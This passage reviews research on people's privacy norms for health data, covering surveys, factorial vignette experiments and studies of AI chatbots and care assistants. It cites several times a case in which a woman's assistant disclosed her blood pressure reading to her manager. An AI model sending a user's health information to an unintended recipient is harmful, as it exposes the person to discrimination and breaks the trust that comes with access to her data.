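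Napoli and colleagues filtered their respondents in a similar way. Respondents who were uncomfortable with the collection of identifiable video answered a question about their concerns but never saw the question about sharing the video. The researchers did this to keep a 50-question survey manageable, and they acknowledge that their results on sharing leave out the views of these respondents.

People aged 18 to 34 were less comfortable with identifiable video than people aged 50 to 64 (2.9 against 3.4), and fewer of them would share it with anybody (58% against 75%). Yet the younger group named more recipients for it, an average of 2.9 against 2.2. This may be because the wariest young people never reached the sharing question, so those who answered it were more relaxed than young people overall.

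But the filter cannot be the whole explanation. Only 52% of people over 65 would share identifiable video, so the filter seems to have removed at least as many of them, and those who remained still named just 2.2 recipients. Living arrangements may have mattered too. Across all the data, 52% of the youngest group would share with household members, against 29% of the oldest, but people who live alone have no household members to choose. The difference in comfort is also fairly weak evidence. The researchers tested for age differences in all five kinds of data and found only this one (p = 0.03). With five tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

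### Whether health care is a single context

Napoli and colleagues expected people's answers to differ across the four situations, but most did not. The situation had no significant effect on how likely people were to use the technology, how many concerns they had or how many recipients they named. It affected comfort with only one kind of data, audio, for which average comfort was 3.8 among people imagining a stroke and 3.2 among those imagining diabetes. The researchers point out that a person may accept a microphone that could save their life in an emergency but not want one listening for decades.

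They suggest that participants may have treated health care as the primary context and made little distinction between situations within it. This fits Nissenbaum's theory, in which the context is health care as a whole rather than each illness. It also agrees with an older questionnaire study by Lederer and colleagues about disclosing information through a mobile phone, in which the recipient predicted people's choices better than the situation did. *Cross-Contextual Examination of Older Adults' Privacy Concerns, Behaviors, and Vulnerabilities* reports interviews with 43 Americans aged 65 to 89 about health care, online advertising, social networking and other parts of life. They rarely raised privacy concerns about health care, which suggests that people regard it as a distinct setting with its own expectations.

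However, the survey had only about 95 people in each situation, and a rough calculation suggests that a study of this size would often miss a difference of less than half a point on the five-point scale. Each participant also saw only one situation, so nobody could compare situations. Someone who gives audio a 4 when thinking about diabetes might lower it to a 3 after reading about a stroke, where there is a clearer reason to use a microphone.

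The choice of illnesses also matters. The survey covered diabetes, stroke, heart surgery and a bad cough, which most people can mention at work without much fear. It did not cover HIV, addiction or psychosis, where a patient may care a great deal about which nurse knows. Shvartzshnaider's *The 6th Annual PrivaCI Symposium Report* describes a 2024 discussion of remote monitoring for heart failure, at which researchers still listed the effect of the particular disease as a question for future work. It is safer to conclude only that people treat ordinary physical illness as one context.

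Even the result for audio is less certain than it looks, because the two groups differed in other ways. Women made up about two thirds of the diabetes group but less than half of the stroke group. The stroke group also scored lower on a scale of security awareness, 3.1 against 3.7 out of 5. Chance may have put less cautious people in the stroke group, who might have been more relaxed about microphones in any situation. Imagining a stroke might also have changed how they answered the security questions, which came later. Experiments in which the same person judges many versions of a flow avoid much of this problem.

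### Older people

Home monitoring is often intended for people over 65, but in the Canadian survey they were the age group least likely to say they would use it. They rated their likelihood at 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 among people aged 35 to 49. Yet they did not have significantly more concerns about their data than the other age groups. Some may prefer to see a doctor or dislike gadgets, so a low rating for use is poor evidence that people object to the flow of information.

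Interviews give a better idea of how older people reason. For *A Qualitative Model of Older Adults’ Contextual Decision-Making About Information Sharing* (2020), Frik, Bernd and colleagues interviewed 46 people aged 65 to 95 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They later developed the work into a journal article, *A Model of Contextual Factors Affecting Older Adults’ Information-Sharing Decisions* (2023). When asked what information they would be comfortable sharing, participants usually answered "it depends". They often supplied the missing details themselves, describing who would receive the information and what for. Some gave opposite answers about the same information in different circumstances.

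Many interviewees used doctors and family as stock examples of benevolent recipients, meaning people they expected to use information for somebody's good. This matches the inner circles of the Canadian survey, but sharing data according to those circles would serve some interviewees badly. One man, who was bisexual and had not come out, did not want even his immediate family to know about his private life. Another participant thought the privacy of medical records was "overkill" because he had struggled to order his wife's prescription or speak on her behalf. Most people in their population would share with family, and a monitoring service that sent data to relatives by default would suit the husband, but it might seriously harm the man who had not come out.

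Frik and colleagues sorted what they heard into seven dimensions: the person deciding, the data, the recipient, the benefits, the risks, the technical system and the wider environment. They consider contextual integrity useful for assessing whether a flow seems appropriate, but think it leaves out much of what individuals weigh when they decide and gives little guidance on what counts as a transmission principle. This is partly because contextual integrity is meant to describe norms, not explain individual decisions. Past experience of fraud helps explain why a woman refuses to share her location, but that experience does not necessarily belong in a description of the norm. Her answer to a survey about willingness would reflect both the norm and her history, which are hard to separate.

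Older people also care about having a say once monitoring has begun. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, surveyed 825 Americans, of whom 496 were over 64 and 201 were worried about their own memory. The survey covered location tracking outside the home, audio recording used to look for changes in brain health, and a telepresence robot (a video screen on wheels that a relative can steer around the house). Respondents were fairly comfortable with these technologies when the data went to the main person supporting them. Most also rated all five control options in the survey as very or extremely important, although such options were not standard in these products.

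Berridge and colleagues conclude that comfort depends on control. Their evidence shows that people want control, but respondents rated their comfort before they saw the control options, and they could call every option important without giving anything up. A survey that made people choose between more control and a cheaper or simpler device would better show how much they value control. Even so, the answers make it hard to treat a high comfort score as acceptance of monitoring on any terms.

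It also matters whom researchers survey. Berridge and colleagues describe an earlier study of people who received Meals on Wheels and their adult children. The children liked passive monitoring more than their parents did, and most of them underestimated how well their parents could understand it. A survey of the general public includes many people who would be doing the monitoring. If it finds that most adults accept sensors in older people's homes, much of that acceptance may come from adult children who would be relieved to have their parents monitored.

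### People with long-term illness

People who are ill have more reason to share their health data, but they could also be harmed more if the wrong people receive it. Szeto, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *User Experiences and Attitudes Toward Sharing Wearable Activity Tracker Data*, surveyed 447 people who had used an activity tracker, mostly in the United States and Australia. Of those who answered, 94% were willing to share the data with a healthcare provider, though fewer than half had done so. Since 26% had concerns about sharing it, many must have been willing despite their concerns.

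People with one chronic condition were more likely than healthy people to have shared their data, and their odds of having concerns were also about 2.3 times as high. For people with two or more conditions, the odds of concern were about three times as high. Szeto and colleagues suggest that people who often see doctors have had more occasion to think about the risks. Willingness did not differ between the sick and the healthy, so a survey that recorded only willingness would have missed these differences.

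Many of the Canadian participants in the diabetes group were imagining an illness they did not have. Napoli and colleagues asked whether participants had experienced their assigned condition, but did not report whether the answers of those with that experience differed. Duckert and Barkhuus (2022), in *Protecting Personal Health Data through Privacy Awareness*, asked people with chronic or long-term illness how they perceived the protection of their data. These people used health records they could open themselves, so they knew from experience what a record contains and who has reason to look at it.

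### The conditions of access

None of the Canadian questions varied the transmission principle. A typical item asked participants to complete the sentence "To help manage a chronic condition, I would share identifiable video data with…" by ticking recipients. The purpose was clear, but participants had to guess whether a doctor would see the video once or keep it for ten years, and whether the doctor could pass it on. Two people who both ticked "healthcare providers" could have agreed to different data flows.

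*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with older adults about voice assistants, using cards that represented kinds of data and conditions of use. Participants reconsidered their judgments as the interviewer added cards. One participant might reject a data flow and then find the same information appropriate in written form. Another would give a doctor only the answers to a health questionnaire, since all the doctor needed was for the participant to do the exercises.

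Helmer, Hottenrott and colleagues (2025), in *Postoperative use of fitness trackers for continuous monitoring of vital signs*, included a condition of this kind in a survey. They gave 33 surgical patients at a German hospital a smartwatch or fitness tracker to wear throughout their stay, then asked how far they agreed with eleven statements. One statement was that the patient would like the family doctor to have access to the measurements "just in my presence", and another was that the patient would like the doctor to have access "always and in real-time". The distinction is sensible because a doctor who looks at the readings with the patient can ask about them, while one who monitors them remotely may misinterpret them.

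Of the 33 patients, 28 (85%) agreed with access only in their presence and 25 (76%) agreed with constant access. Helmer and colleagues conclude that patients prefer to be present, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). At least 20 patients must also have agreed with both statements, even though a doctor cannot follow both arrangements. Eleven patients strongly agreed with every statement on the questionnaire. Many probably took both statements as questions about whether they trusted their family doctor, and said yes. The researchers also filled in the questionnaire with the patients, which may have encouraged them to agree. Requiring patients to choose one arrangement might have revealed a real preference about the transmission principle.

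### Recipients missing from the list

The list of recipients in the Canadian survey did not include AI assistants, insurers, employers or researchers. It also combined government with non-profit organisations, so a health ministry, a tax office and a diabetes charity all fell under one option. The closest option to an AI assistant was the device manufacturer, which 24% chose. But an assistant that reads a person's email has access to different information about them than the manufacturer of a blood pressure cuff does, and the survey does not show whether participants would have been more or less willing to share with the assistant.

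A small recent study shows how uncertain that guess would be. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults spent three days using a voice assistant designed for care. On a seven-point scale, they were slightly more comfortable with the assistant using their data (5.50) than with it sharing the data with clinicians (5.28) or with the relatives and others who helped care for them (5.05). Taken literally, these ratings would put the assistant in the innermost circle of data recipients.

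The ratings for the assistant and the humans are not quite comparable, however. Participants rated the assistant using their data to personalise its own support, but for the humans they rated the assistant passing data on to them. They also answered about the humans on the second day and about the assistant on the third, after more time with it. Viranda and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as general privacy norms or as a sign of greater trust in AI. The assistant they studied was also specialised for care and had no need for data such as work email.

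### How far opinions reveal norms

Opinion surveys provide some evidence of norms. Researchers in Canada, the United States and Saudi Arabia asked different questions of different kinds of people, and each time respondents favored doctors over family or friends as recipients of health information. A flaw in one questionnaire could not produce that agreement. We would expect this pattern if people share an expectation that health information belongs first with those who provide care.

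The surveys are less informative about recipients who divide opinion. The finding that 62% of people would share data with immediate family does not show that a norm allows monitoring companies to send it to relatives. Both the people who would share and those who would not may believe that the patient should decide, and that a company would be wrong to decide for them. The importance that people in Berridge and colleagues' survey placed on control suggests this. A question about what "I would share" measures how people would choose. To find out whether they think the choice should be theirs, a researcher would have to ask whether a clinic or company may share their data without consulting them, and whether they would blame it if it did.

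The same wording also makes the patient the sender. Napoli and colleagues learned whether people would give their data to a doctor or a manufacturer, but not whether they would accept the doctor sending it to a hospital or the manufacturer selling it. Most of the feared misuse would occur in these onward flows, and people may give them little thought. The older Americans interviewed about five areas of life focused on when their data was collected and trusted service providers to protect it afterwards.

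This limits how far the surveys apply to the woman whose assistant told her manager about her blood pressure. They support the view that the reading belonged with the nurse. But the Canadian list did not include managers, and no participant considered a message that software wrote and sent in the patient's name. A researcher could reasonably guess that employers would fall outside even the outermost circle, but that guess would rest almost entirely on common knowledge about work and medicine rather than on the survey.

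## Experiments that vary one feature of a health data flow at a time

Whether people accept an employer seeing their health information depends on what the information is and why the employer wants it. Feng, Stenger and Zhang (2024), in *Contextual Acceptance of COVID-19 Mitigation Mobile Apps in the United States*, asked Americans about sharing data through COVID-19 apps. When the recipient was an employer, 70% of the answers were "acceptable" or "somewhat acceptable". One respondent explained that sharing helped coworkers feel safe. That reason does not apply to blood pressure readings, because high blood pressure is not contagious.

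Feng and colleagues used factorial vignettes, which are short scenarios whose features researchers vary at random, to estimate how each feature of a data flow affects people's ratings.

### How a factorial vignette works

A researcher first decides which of the five parameters of an information flow to vary. Each parameter that varies is a factor, and the values it can take are its levels. Feng and colleagues made the respondent both the sender and the subject in every scenario. They varied the type of information (three levels), the recipient (ten) and the purpose (two), which gives 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 scenarios. In one of them, the respondent would share a recent COVID-19 test result with an employer to work in person. Few people would answer sixty such questions carefully, so each of the 674 respondents rated ten scenarios drawn at random.

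The random draw lets researchers identify what caused a difference in ratings. Cautious people are as likely to receive a scenario about a hospital as one about an employer, and test results appear about equally often with both. If hospitals then score higher, the difference must be due to the recipient or to chance.

Suppose researchers ask about sending a patient's blood pressure reading to a nurse or to the maker of the cuff, either with her consent or without asking her. People rate each flow from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). These average ratings are invented:

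| Recipient | Without asking | With consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Maker of the cuff | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A regression would summarise them like this:

```
rating = 5.0 − 3.5 × maker + 1.0 × consent
             + 1.5 × (maker × consent) + person + error
```

Here "maker" is 1 if the reading goes to the maker and 0 if it goes to the nurse, and "consent" is 1 if the patient has agreed and 0 if nobody asked her. The baseline of 5.0 is the rating when the reading goes to the nurse without consent. Consent adds 1.0 to the rating for the nurse but 2.5 for the maker. The extra 1.5 comes from the product of the two factors, called an interaction. We would expect interactions under contextual integrity, because a flow's acceptability depends on all its features together. The "person" term allows for people who rate everything high or low, and "error" covers the remaining variation.

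Researchers often use a version of this model designed for ordered answers, which gives its results as odds ratios. If a person is as likely to accept a flow as to reject it, the odds of acceptance are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 3 changes those odds to 3 to 1, which raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 75%.

### From phone apps to smart homes

Kumar and colleagues credit Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, with adapting the method to contextual integrity. In an early survey about mobile phones, which Martin and a colleague ran four times in 2013 and 2014, 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes, about forty each. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, then used vignettes to test two older kinds of survey, one that asked people which information was sensitive and one that sorted them into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". When 569 people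 rated vignettes that varied the recipient and the use of the data, these categories mattered little compared with the features of the flow. Even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes, on average, as not meeting their privacy expectations.

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, applied the approach on a much larger scale. They combined eight devices that might send information, eight recipients, nine kinds of information and thirteen conditions (including no condition) to produce nearly 7,500 possible flows. They removed those that made no sense for the devices of the time, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, and divided the remaining 3,840 into 48 sets, each covering one device and one kind of information. Each of the 1,731 American participants rated the flows in one set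 from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

The recipient and the condition affected the ratings most. Average scores ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across pairs of recipient and condition, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across pairs of device and information. With the owner's consent, the average was positive for every recipient, even government intelligence agencies. The advertising and indefinite storage conditions always scored below −0.8.

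The survey's layout may have exaggerated this contrast. Participants saw the conditions together in one grid, and anyone who reads "if its owner has given consent" near "if the information is stored indefinitely" will naturally rate them differently. Participants could not compare two devices or two kinds of information in this way.

### Recipients

In Feng and colleagues' study of COVID-19 apps, the recipient had by far the largest effect on whether people accepted a data flow. Relative to essential stores such as grocers, the odds ratio was 146 for health care providers, 16 for airlines on international flights, 11 for employers and 0.35 for nonessential stores. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities, although Feng and colleagues interpret an odds ratio of 2 as meaning that people are twice as likely to accept a flow. People cannot be 146 times as likely to accept a flow to health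 care providers if even 1% accept one to grocers, because the result would exceed 100%. The raw answers differ less dramatically, with 82% of those about health care providers favourable, compared with 62% of all answers.

In *A preregistered vignette experiment on determinants of health data sharing behavior*, Silber, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) had about a thousand people in Germany rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to share data to help fight cancer. Each person rated three of 18 vignettes: one about data from phone and wearable sensors, one about medical records and one about blood samples. They were 0.66 points less willing to share with a private company, and 0.38 points less willing to share with a public health agency, than with a university research centre.

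van Schyndel, van Noord and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Personal Data Spaces for Citizen-Centered Health Data Governance*, also found that recipients mattered. They asked 1,041 adults in Flanders about sharing data from a proposed personal "vault" for health information. Whether the recipient was public or private made a larger difference than the purpose. However, their twelve vignettes changed other features too. One offered lifestyle data to a family doctor for tailored care, while another offered a record of medicine purchases to a pharmaceutical company for marketing. If people preferred the first, the kind of data might be part of the reason.

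### Purposes and conditions

Feng and colleagues found that purpose by itself had no significant effect. But they compared public health only with everyday purposes such as entering a building or using a service, which they had to combine into a single level to make their model work. Few people would object to either kind of purpose.

*Understanding contextual expectations for sharing wearables' data* (Bourgeus, Vandercruysse and Verhulst, 2024) included targeted advertising, a purpose that many people dislike. Each of the 500 Flemish respondents rated 18 vignettes on a seven-point scale. Averaged over the other features, data flows scored 4.5 for scientific research, 4.1 for developing new functions and 3.0 for targeted advertising. Scores differed by only 0.3 points between data the user decided to share and data the device shared automatically.

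The vignettes never named a recipient, though, because Bourgeus and colleagues treated the recipient as fixed. Respondents may have pictured a university when they read about research and an advertiser when they read about advertising, so some of the 1.5-point difference between these purposes may reflect the imagined recipients.

Silber and colleagues found that people were 0.26 points less willing to share data for personal health advice than for a research programme. They had expected a personal benefit to make people more willing. The wording may partly explain the result, since the vignettes about advice also promised that the data would be anonymous, and a careful reader might wonder how an organisation could send personal advice to someone it could not identify.

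Consent had a large effect in the smart home survey, but Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, found little difference between requiring people's agreement and allowing their data to be used unless they refused. In Germany, Spain and the UK, 1,682 people in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023 rated how appropriate it would be for researchers or public agencies to use several kinds of data. The two results are compatible because Apthorpe and colleagues compared consent with no condition, while both of Gerdon's arrangements informed people and gave them a choice.

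Gerdon also tested a third arrangement, in which an independent ethics committee had to approve the use. Respondents tended to rate it lower than requiring the person's agreement, which is surprising for an extra safeguard. But this vignette also put the data in a national storage centre, and respondents may have disliked the centre more than they valued the committee.

The table compares the five health studies. Numbers are the largest differences between levels, in points on a seven-point scale.

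| Study | Respondents | Recipient | Purpose | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 674, United States | Very large | None found | None found by itself |
| Silber and colleagues | About 1,000, Germany | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bourgeus and colleagues | 500, Flanders | Not varied | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gerdon | 1,682 and 1,795, Germany, Spain and UK | Small, differs by country | Tied to the recipient | Largest of all features |
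| van Schyndel and colleagues | 1,041, Flanders | Larger than purpose | Smaller than recipient | Not separated |

The recipient mattered in every study that varied it, but the size of an effect depends on which options researchers compare. The recipient mattered a great deal when the choice was between a hospital and a department store, but much less when Gerdon compared researchers at a university with researchers at an internet company. Purpose mattered little in studies where every purpose was respectable, but a great deal when advertising was included. These studies therefore cannot show whether recipient or purpose matters more in general.

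The studies also differ on interactions between features. Feng and colleagues found that the odds ratio for health care providers fell from 146 to 28 when the information came from contact tracing, which some respondents considered inaccurate or no longer necessary. Silber and colleagues found no interactions between data type and recipient, or between recipient and purpose, and called this "somewhat striking" from the viewpoint of contextual integrity. They suggest that similar expectations may apply throughout health care. But all their vignettes involved cancer, consent and a guarantee against misuse. None described a clearly inappropriate flow, so a bad combination had little chance to stand out.

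### Sensitive data that people readily share

In Gerdon's experiment, people accepted the use of health data more than that of household energy, phone location or social media data, even though health data are often considered especially sensitive. The exception was the first wave in the UK, where health and energy data scored about the same. Bourgeus and colleagues found that the risk of heart disease was more acceptable to share (4.1 on average) than weight (3.8) or location (3.6). Silber and colleagues found that people were more willing to share blood samples than sensor data, although the researchers had expected them to be least willing to give blood because of the effort involved.

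People may call information sensitive because it could do great harm if the wrong people had it, yet accept its use in these vignettes because most of them send it to a suitable recipient for a good reason. Martin and Nissenbaum found that whether a use of "sensitive" information met people's expectations depended heavily on who received it and for what purpose. Gerdon's results fit this explanation. People who considered a kind of data more sensitive accepted its use less, but the use of health data was still more accepted than that of other data after Gerdon adjusted for sensitivity.

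If this explanation is right, health data should lose some of their advantage when the purpose is unrelated to health. Bourgeus and colleagues found that heart disease risk scored about 0.8 points above location when the purpose was research, but only 0.3 points above it for advertising. Some advantage remained even though using a person's risk of heart disease to sell them things seems a plain misuse of medical information. They suggest that a risk may feel less serious than a fact about the present, such as one's weight.

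Gerdon's comparison also depends on which purposes went with which data. In the vignettes, researchers used health data to study diseases and public agencies used location data to plan infrastructure, which kept the scenarios realistic. The result shows that people accept the use of health data for health purposes more readily than the use of location data for planning, but not that they would accept health data in a work calendar.

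### Differences between countries

Respondents in the UK were the most accepting overall in Gerdon's first wave, followed by those in Spain and then Germany. Public agencies were relatively less popular in Germany than elsewhere. Gerdon had asked whether people in more individualistic countries would want more control over their data, but the results did not clearly show that they would. The UK is the most individualistic of the three by the usual index, yet its respondents accepted the most and cared little whether the recipient needed their agreement. Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of a cultural trait, since they also differ in their health systems, laws and recent politics.

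Results can also change within one country. In an earlier German experiment by Gerdon, Nissenbaum and others, people preferred a private company to a public authority as a recipient. Silber and colleagues found the reverse in 2022. They suggest this may be because their vignettes named more specific public institutions, or because the pandemic had changed people's trust in public authorities. A difference between two countries is therefore hard to interpret unless both surveys used the same wording at the same time, as Gerdon's did.

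Most of this evidence comes from western Europe and the United States. *Incentives and Trust Are the Main Drivers of Recruiting Participants* reports an experiment in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda on whether people would join a health survey and give blood. The vignettes varied the topic, sponsor and payment. None of the five health studies in the table varied payment, so they cannot show whether payment would matter as much in Europe or the United States.

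### Hypothetical answers and hidden disagreement

People who rate vignettes do not have to share anything. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compared such ratings with behaviour, though for social media data rather than health data. Respondents in Hungary rated how willing they would be to donate their data to researchers, and nine months later the researchers asked 769 of them to donate. Of these, 62% consented and 21% completed the donation. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was only 0.28.

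This is a serious problem for predicting how many people will share their data. It matters less for studying norms, because 24% of the group dropped out while downloading and uploading their files, which suggests that many found the task tedious, not that they thought the flow was wrong. Kmetty and Stefkovics also found that attitudes better predicted stated willingness, while demographic characteristics better predicted donation. A vignette study may therefore mislead researchers about who will share, as well as how many.

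The survey questions also differ. Silber and colleagues asked how likely respondents would be to share their own data, which concerns personal choice. Gerdon asked how appropriate it would be to use "a person's" data, which comes closer to a norm. Bourgeus and colleagues, in their English translation, asked how comfortable people were but offered answers from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". Vitak (2023), comparing the United States and the Netherlands, avoided this confusion by asking separately whether a use was appropriate and whether it would concern the respondent.

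An average rating can also hide disagreement. A score of 4 out of 7 might mean that everyone was indifferent, or that half the respondents strongly approved and half strongly disapproved. In Bourgeus and colleagues' model, respondents differed greatly in how leniently they rated overall. The gap between an average respondent and a fairly lenient one (one standard deviation above the average) was about as large as the effect of changing the purpose from advertising to new functions. People may therefore agree that research is a better purpose than advertising but disagree about whether either is acceptable.

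Ratings are also a poor way to study trade-offs. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) considers how many false matches the public would tolerate in a system that screens air passengers. It notes that a five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish between similar numbers of errors, and that ordinary vignettes can't easily show what people would gain in return. Designers of home monitors face a similar trade-off, because a more sensitive alarm catches more emergencies but sends the nurse more unnecessary readings.

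### How researchers put the theory into practice

Respondents can rate only the conditions that researchers think to include. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for conditions in interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers. They found eleven conditions under which interviewees said a flow of information to doctors or insurers would be fine. Gerdon's three arrangements for consent would not have captured two of the views they heard. One person was comfortable with a doctor knowing the data but less so with having it in a file, and another thought the doctor should see a summary instead of every activity.

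Researchers also disagree about how to classify purpose. Feng and colleagues treat it as a transmission principle, and Roemmich and colleagues make it a sixth parameter. Kumar and colleagues assign it to the context, because purposes partly define a context such as health care. If they are right, a vignette that replaces treatment with advertising moves the information into a different context, in which even a nurse would no longer be acting as a nurse. The drop in ratings would still be real, but researchers could not attribute it to a change in one parameter within health care.

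Vignettes also leave out the evaluation of a flow, a gap that Kumar and colleagues criticise in empirical work. Vignettes are most useful for the fifth step in the nine-step version of Nissenbaum's procedure, finding the existing norms. Gerdon similarly acknowledges that a snapshot of public opinion does not by itself give anyone a "social license" for a questionable use of data.

Another difficulty is that a vignette usually describes a single flow. In a summary of the smart home survey for general readers, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues give the example of a device that sends its owner's location to her phone, which then sends it to a company's server. She may accept the first flow and object to the second. The survey included a personal assistant such as the Amazon Echo as a sender, but only as a home device that passes on one kind of information at a time. A participant could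 have approved of a blood pressure cuff sending readings to an assistant, and of an assistant answering her email, without considering that the readings might end up in a reply.

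## What people say about AI assistants that hold their data

The woman with high blood pressure let her assistant use both her health data and her email. Most ChatGPT users seem unwilling to do the same. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 users in the United States about giving chatbots access to their email. The average answer was 16.6 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), so at least two thirds must have answered below the neutral point of 50. About three quarters of the 300 used ChatGPT at least once a week.

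### Access to more of a person's data

Tran and colleagues asked about four kinds of data and two rewards: more personalised answers and a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

| Data the chatbot could use | For more personalised answers | For the premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

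Only chat history scored above neutral, and the company that runs the chatbot already holds it. Sensitivity does not explain the order. In the same survey, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than email. Yet they were much more willing to let a chatbot use their old chats than their messages. They may expect data to stay in the service where they put it. Uses of chat history outside the chatbot also scored below neutral, slightly for improving search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9) and well below for moderating content on their social media (32.6).

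Tran and colleagues conclude that AI companies should not assume people will combine their data across contexts. This is a fair warning, but the questions described little benefit from sharing. "More personalized responses and insights" is a vague return for access to a whole inbox, and somebody who refuses it might still connect her email to have routine messages answered. The subscription raised the average for email by eight points, even though the offer mentioned no task that needed email. Answers also varied a good deal, so the abstract's claim that respondents "uniformly rejected" such sharing is too strong. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plans, so the results are exploratory.

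### Safeguards on shared chats

Each respondent also rated 30 vignettes about chats that had gone to someone else for appropriateness and concern, which produced 9,000 ratings of each. Tran and colleagues randomly varied seven features: the recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, what the user knew, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained personally identifying details. In one possible vignette, an insurance company in the European Union receives a user's health conversations to train AI models, without the user's knowledge.

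Informing the user, anonymising the chats and removing identifying details made a difference. The researchers found no significant effect of recipient, location, purpose or kind of conversation. It did not seem to matter whether a hospital or a technology company received the chats, or whether they were used for research or advertising.

The safeguards had small effects, however. The model's baseline is a US hospital that receives all of a user's chats to improve people's experience with AI, with every safeguard in place. Removing the safeguards lowers the appropriateness rating as follows:

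```
  41.4   all three safeguards in place
 − 4.2   user not informed
 − 1.4   chats not anonymised
 − 2.0   identifying details left in
 ------
  33.8   no safeguards
```

Both totals are below 50, so the flow was still unwelcome with the safeguards, though slightly less so. Respondents' general outlook mattered at least as much. The model predicts that a person whose trust in websites is 40 points higher than another's would rate the vignettes about nine points higher, which is more than the combined effect of all three safeguards.

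Tran and colleagues emphasise consent, but their results are stronger evidence that notice matters. In the best case, the user "was asked for consent" before the data was collected, but the vignette did not specify that the user had agreed or that the request covered sharing. Ratings were only 0.4 points lower when the user was merely informed, a difference well within chance. They dropped when the user was told nothing. In the smart home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, average ratings were positive for every recipient when the owner "has given consent". This difference in wording may explain some of the contrast between the two studies.

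The preprint's results table appears to contain copying errors. In the appropriateness results, the two rows on location repeat figures from the rows on technology companies and computer scientists. The t-value for users who were only informed is about ten times too large for its estimate, although the estimate agrees with its p-value. The p-value for anonymisation should be about 0.02, not below 0.001. These apparent errors don't change the calculation above, and Tran and colleagues name the same three safeguards in the published abstract.

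### The assistant and the company behind it

The vignettes were about outsiders who receive a person's chats, but the assistant and the company that runs it are also recipients. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They concluded that participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they had the assistant or the company in mind.

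Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. They thought of the assistant as a helper that needed the information and would not judge them. One blind or low-vision participant compared it with drivers who had cancelled a ride after learning that the passenger was blind. These participants knew that a company ran the assistant, but this did not seem to affect what they disclosed.

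Three others thought mainly about the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. One of them, who is blind, shared only instructions, such as how to format text for a screen reader. This participant had a sighted spouse and a paid service that described images, so being cautious was easier than it would be for someone who depended on AI. Taheri and colleagues acknowledge that two of the three were among the lightest users, so inexperience may explain part of the difference.

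They also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind with a similar result. In it, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If a technology company received the images, only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader. The drop is large, but the two scenarios differ in storage as well as recipient, and the two percentages may cover different groups.

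This helps to explain why the older adults who tried a care assistant for Viranda and colleagues were slightly more comfortable with it using their data than with it passing the data on to people. The researchers had told them beforehand that only the research team could access their data, and checked that they understood. Participants therefore had little reason to worry about a company. Their ratings, from 1 to 7, also varied with the kind of data:

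| Data | Used by the assistant | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic information | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 |
| Data from wearable devices | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Life memories from reminiscence sessions | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |

For wearable data, which is closest to what a home monitor collects, clinicians scored slightly higher than the assistant. They scored lowest for life memories, which a doctor rarely needs. Contextual integrity predicts this kind of pattern.

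The comparison between the assistant and people is weaker, partly because participants rated the two on different days. Sharing also went through the assistant, which already had the data, so sharing with a person meant adding a recipient. Someone could trust her doctor more than the assistant and still prefer that fewer parties had her data. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions, so that a person could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of summaries for her family.

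The sample may also have been biased in the assistant's favour. The analysis covers only the 80 of 98 enrolled people who completed all three days, and anyone who disliked the assistant had a reason to leave early.

*Advice from a Doctor or AI?* (2024) more directly compares human doctors and AI as recipients of data from home monitors. Its three studies varied the adviser, whether the patient's blood pressure was normal or high, and the level of security risk. Participants trusted doctors more, and they were more willing to disclose readings to an adviser they trusted. But at the same level of trust, they were more willing to disclose them to the AI.

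An invented example shows how these two findings can both be true. Suppose people trust doctors 1.5 points more than AI on a seven-point scale, and each point of trust adds 0.6 points to their willingness to disclose. Trust then gives the doctor an advantage of 0.9 points. If people who trust both equally are 0.4 points more willing to tell the AI, the doctor's overall advantage is 0.5 points. If that preference for the AI were 0.9 points, the doctor's overall advantage would disappear, and if it were larger, the AI would have the advantage.

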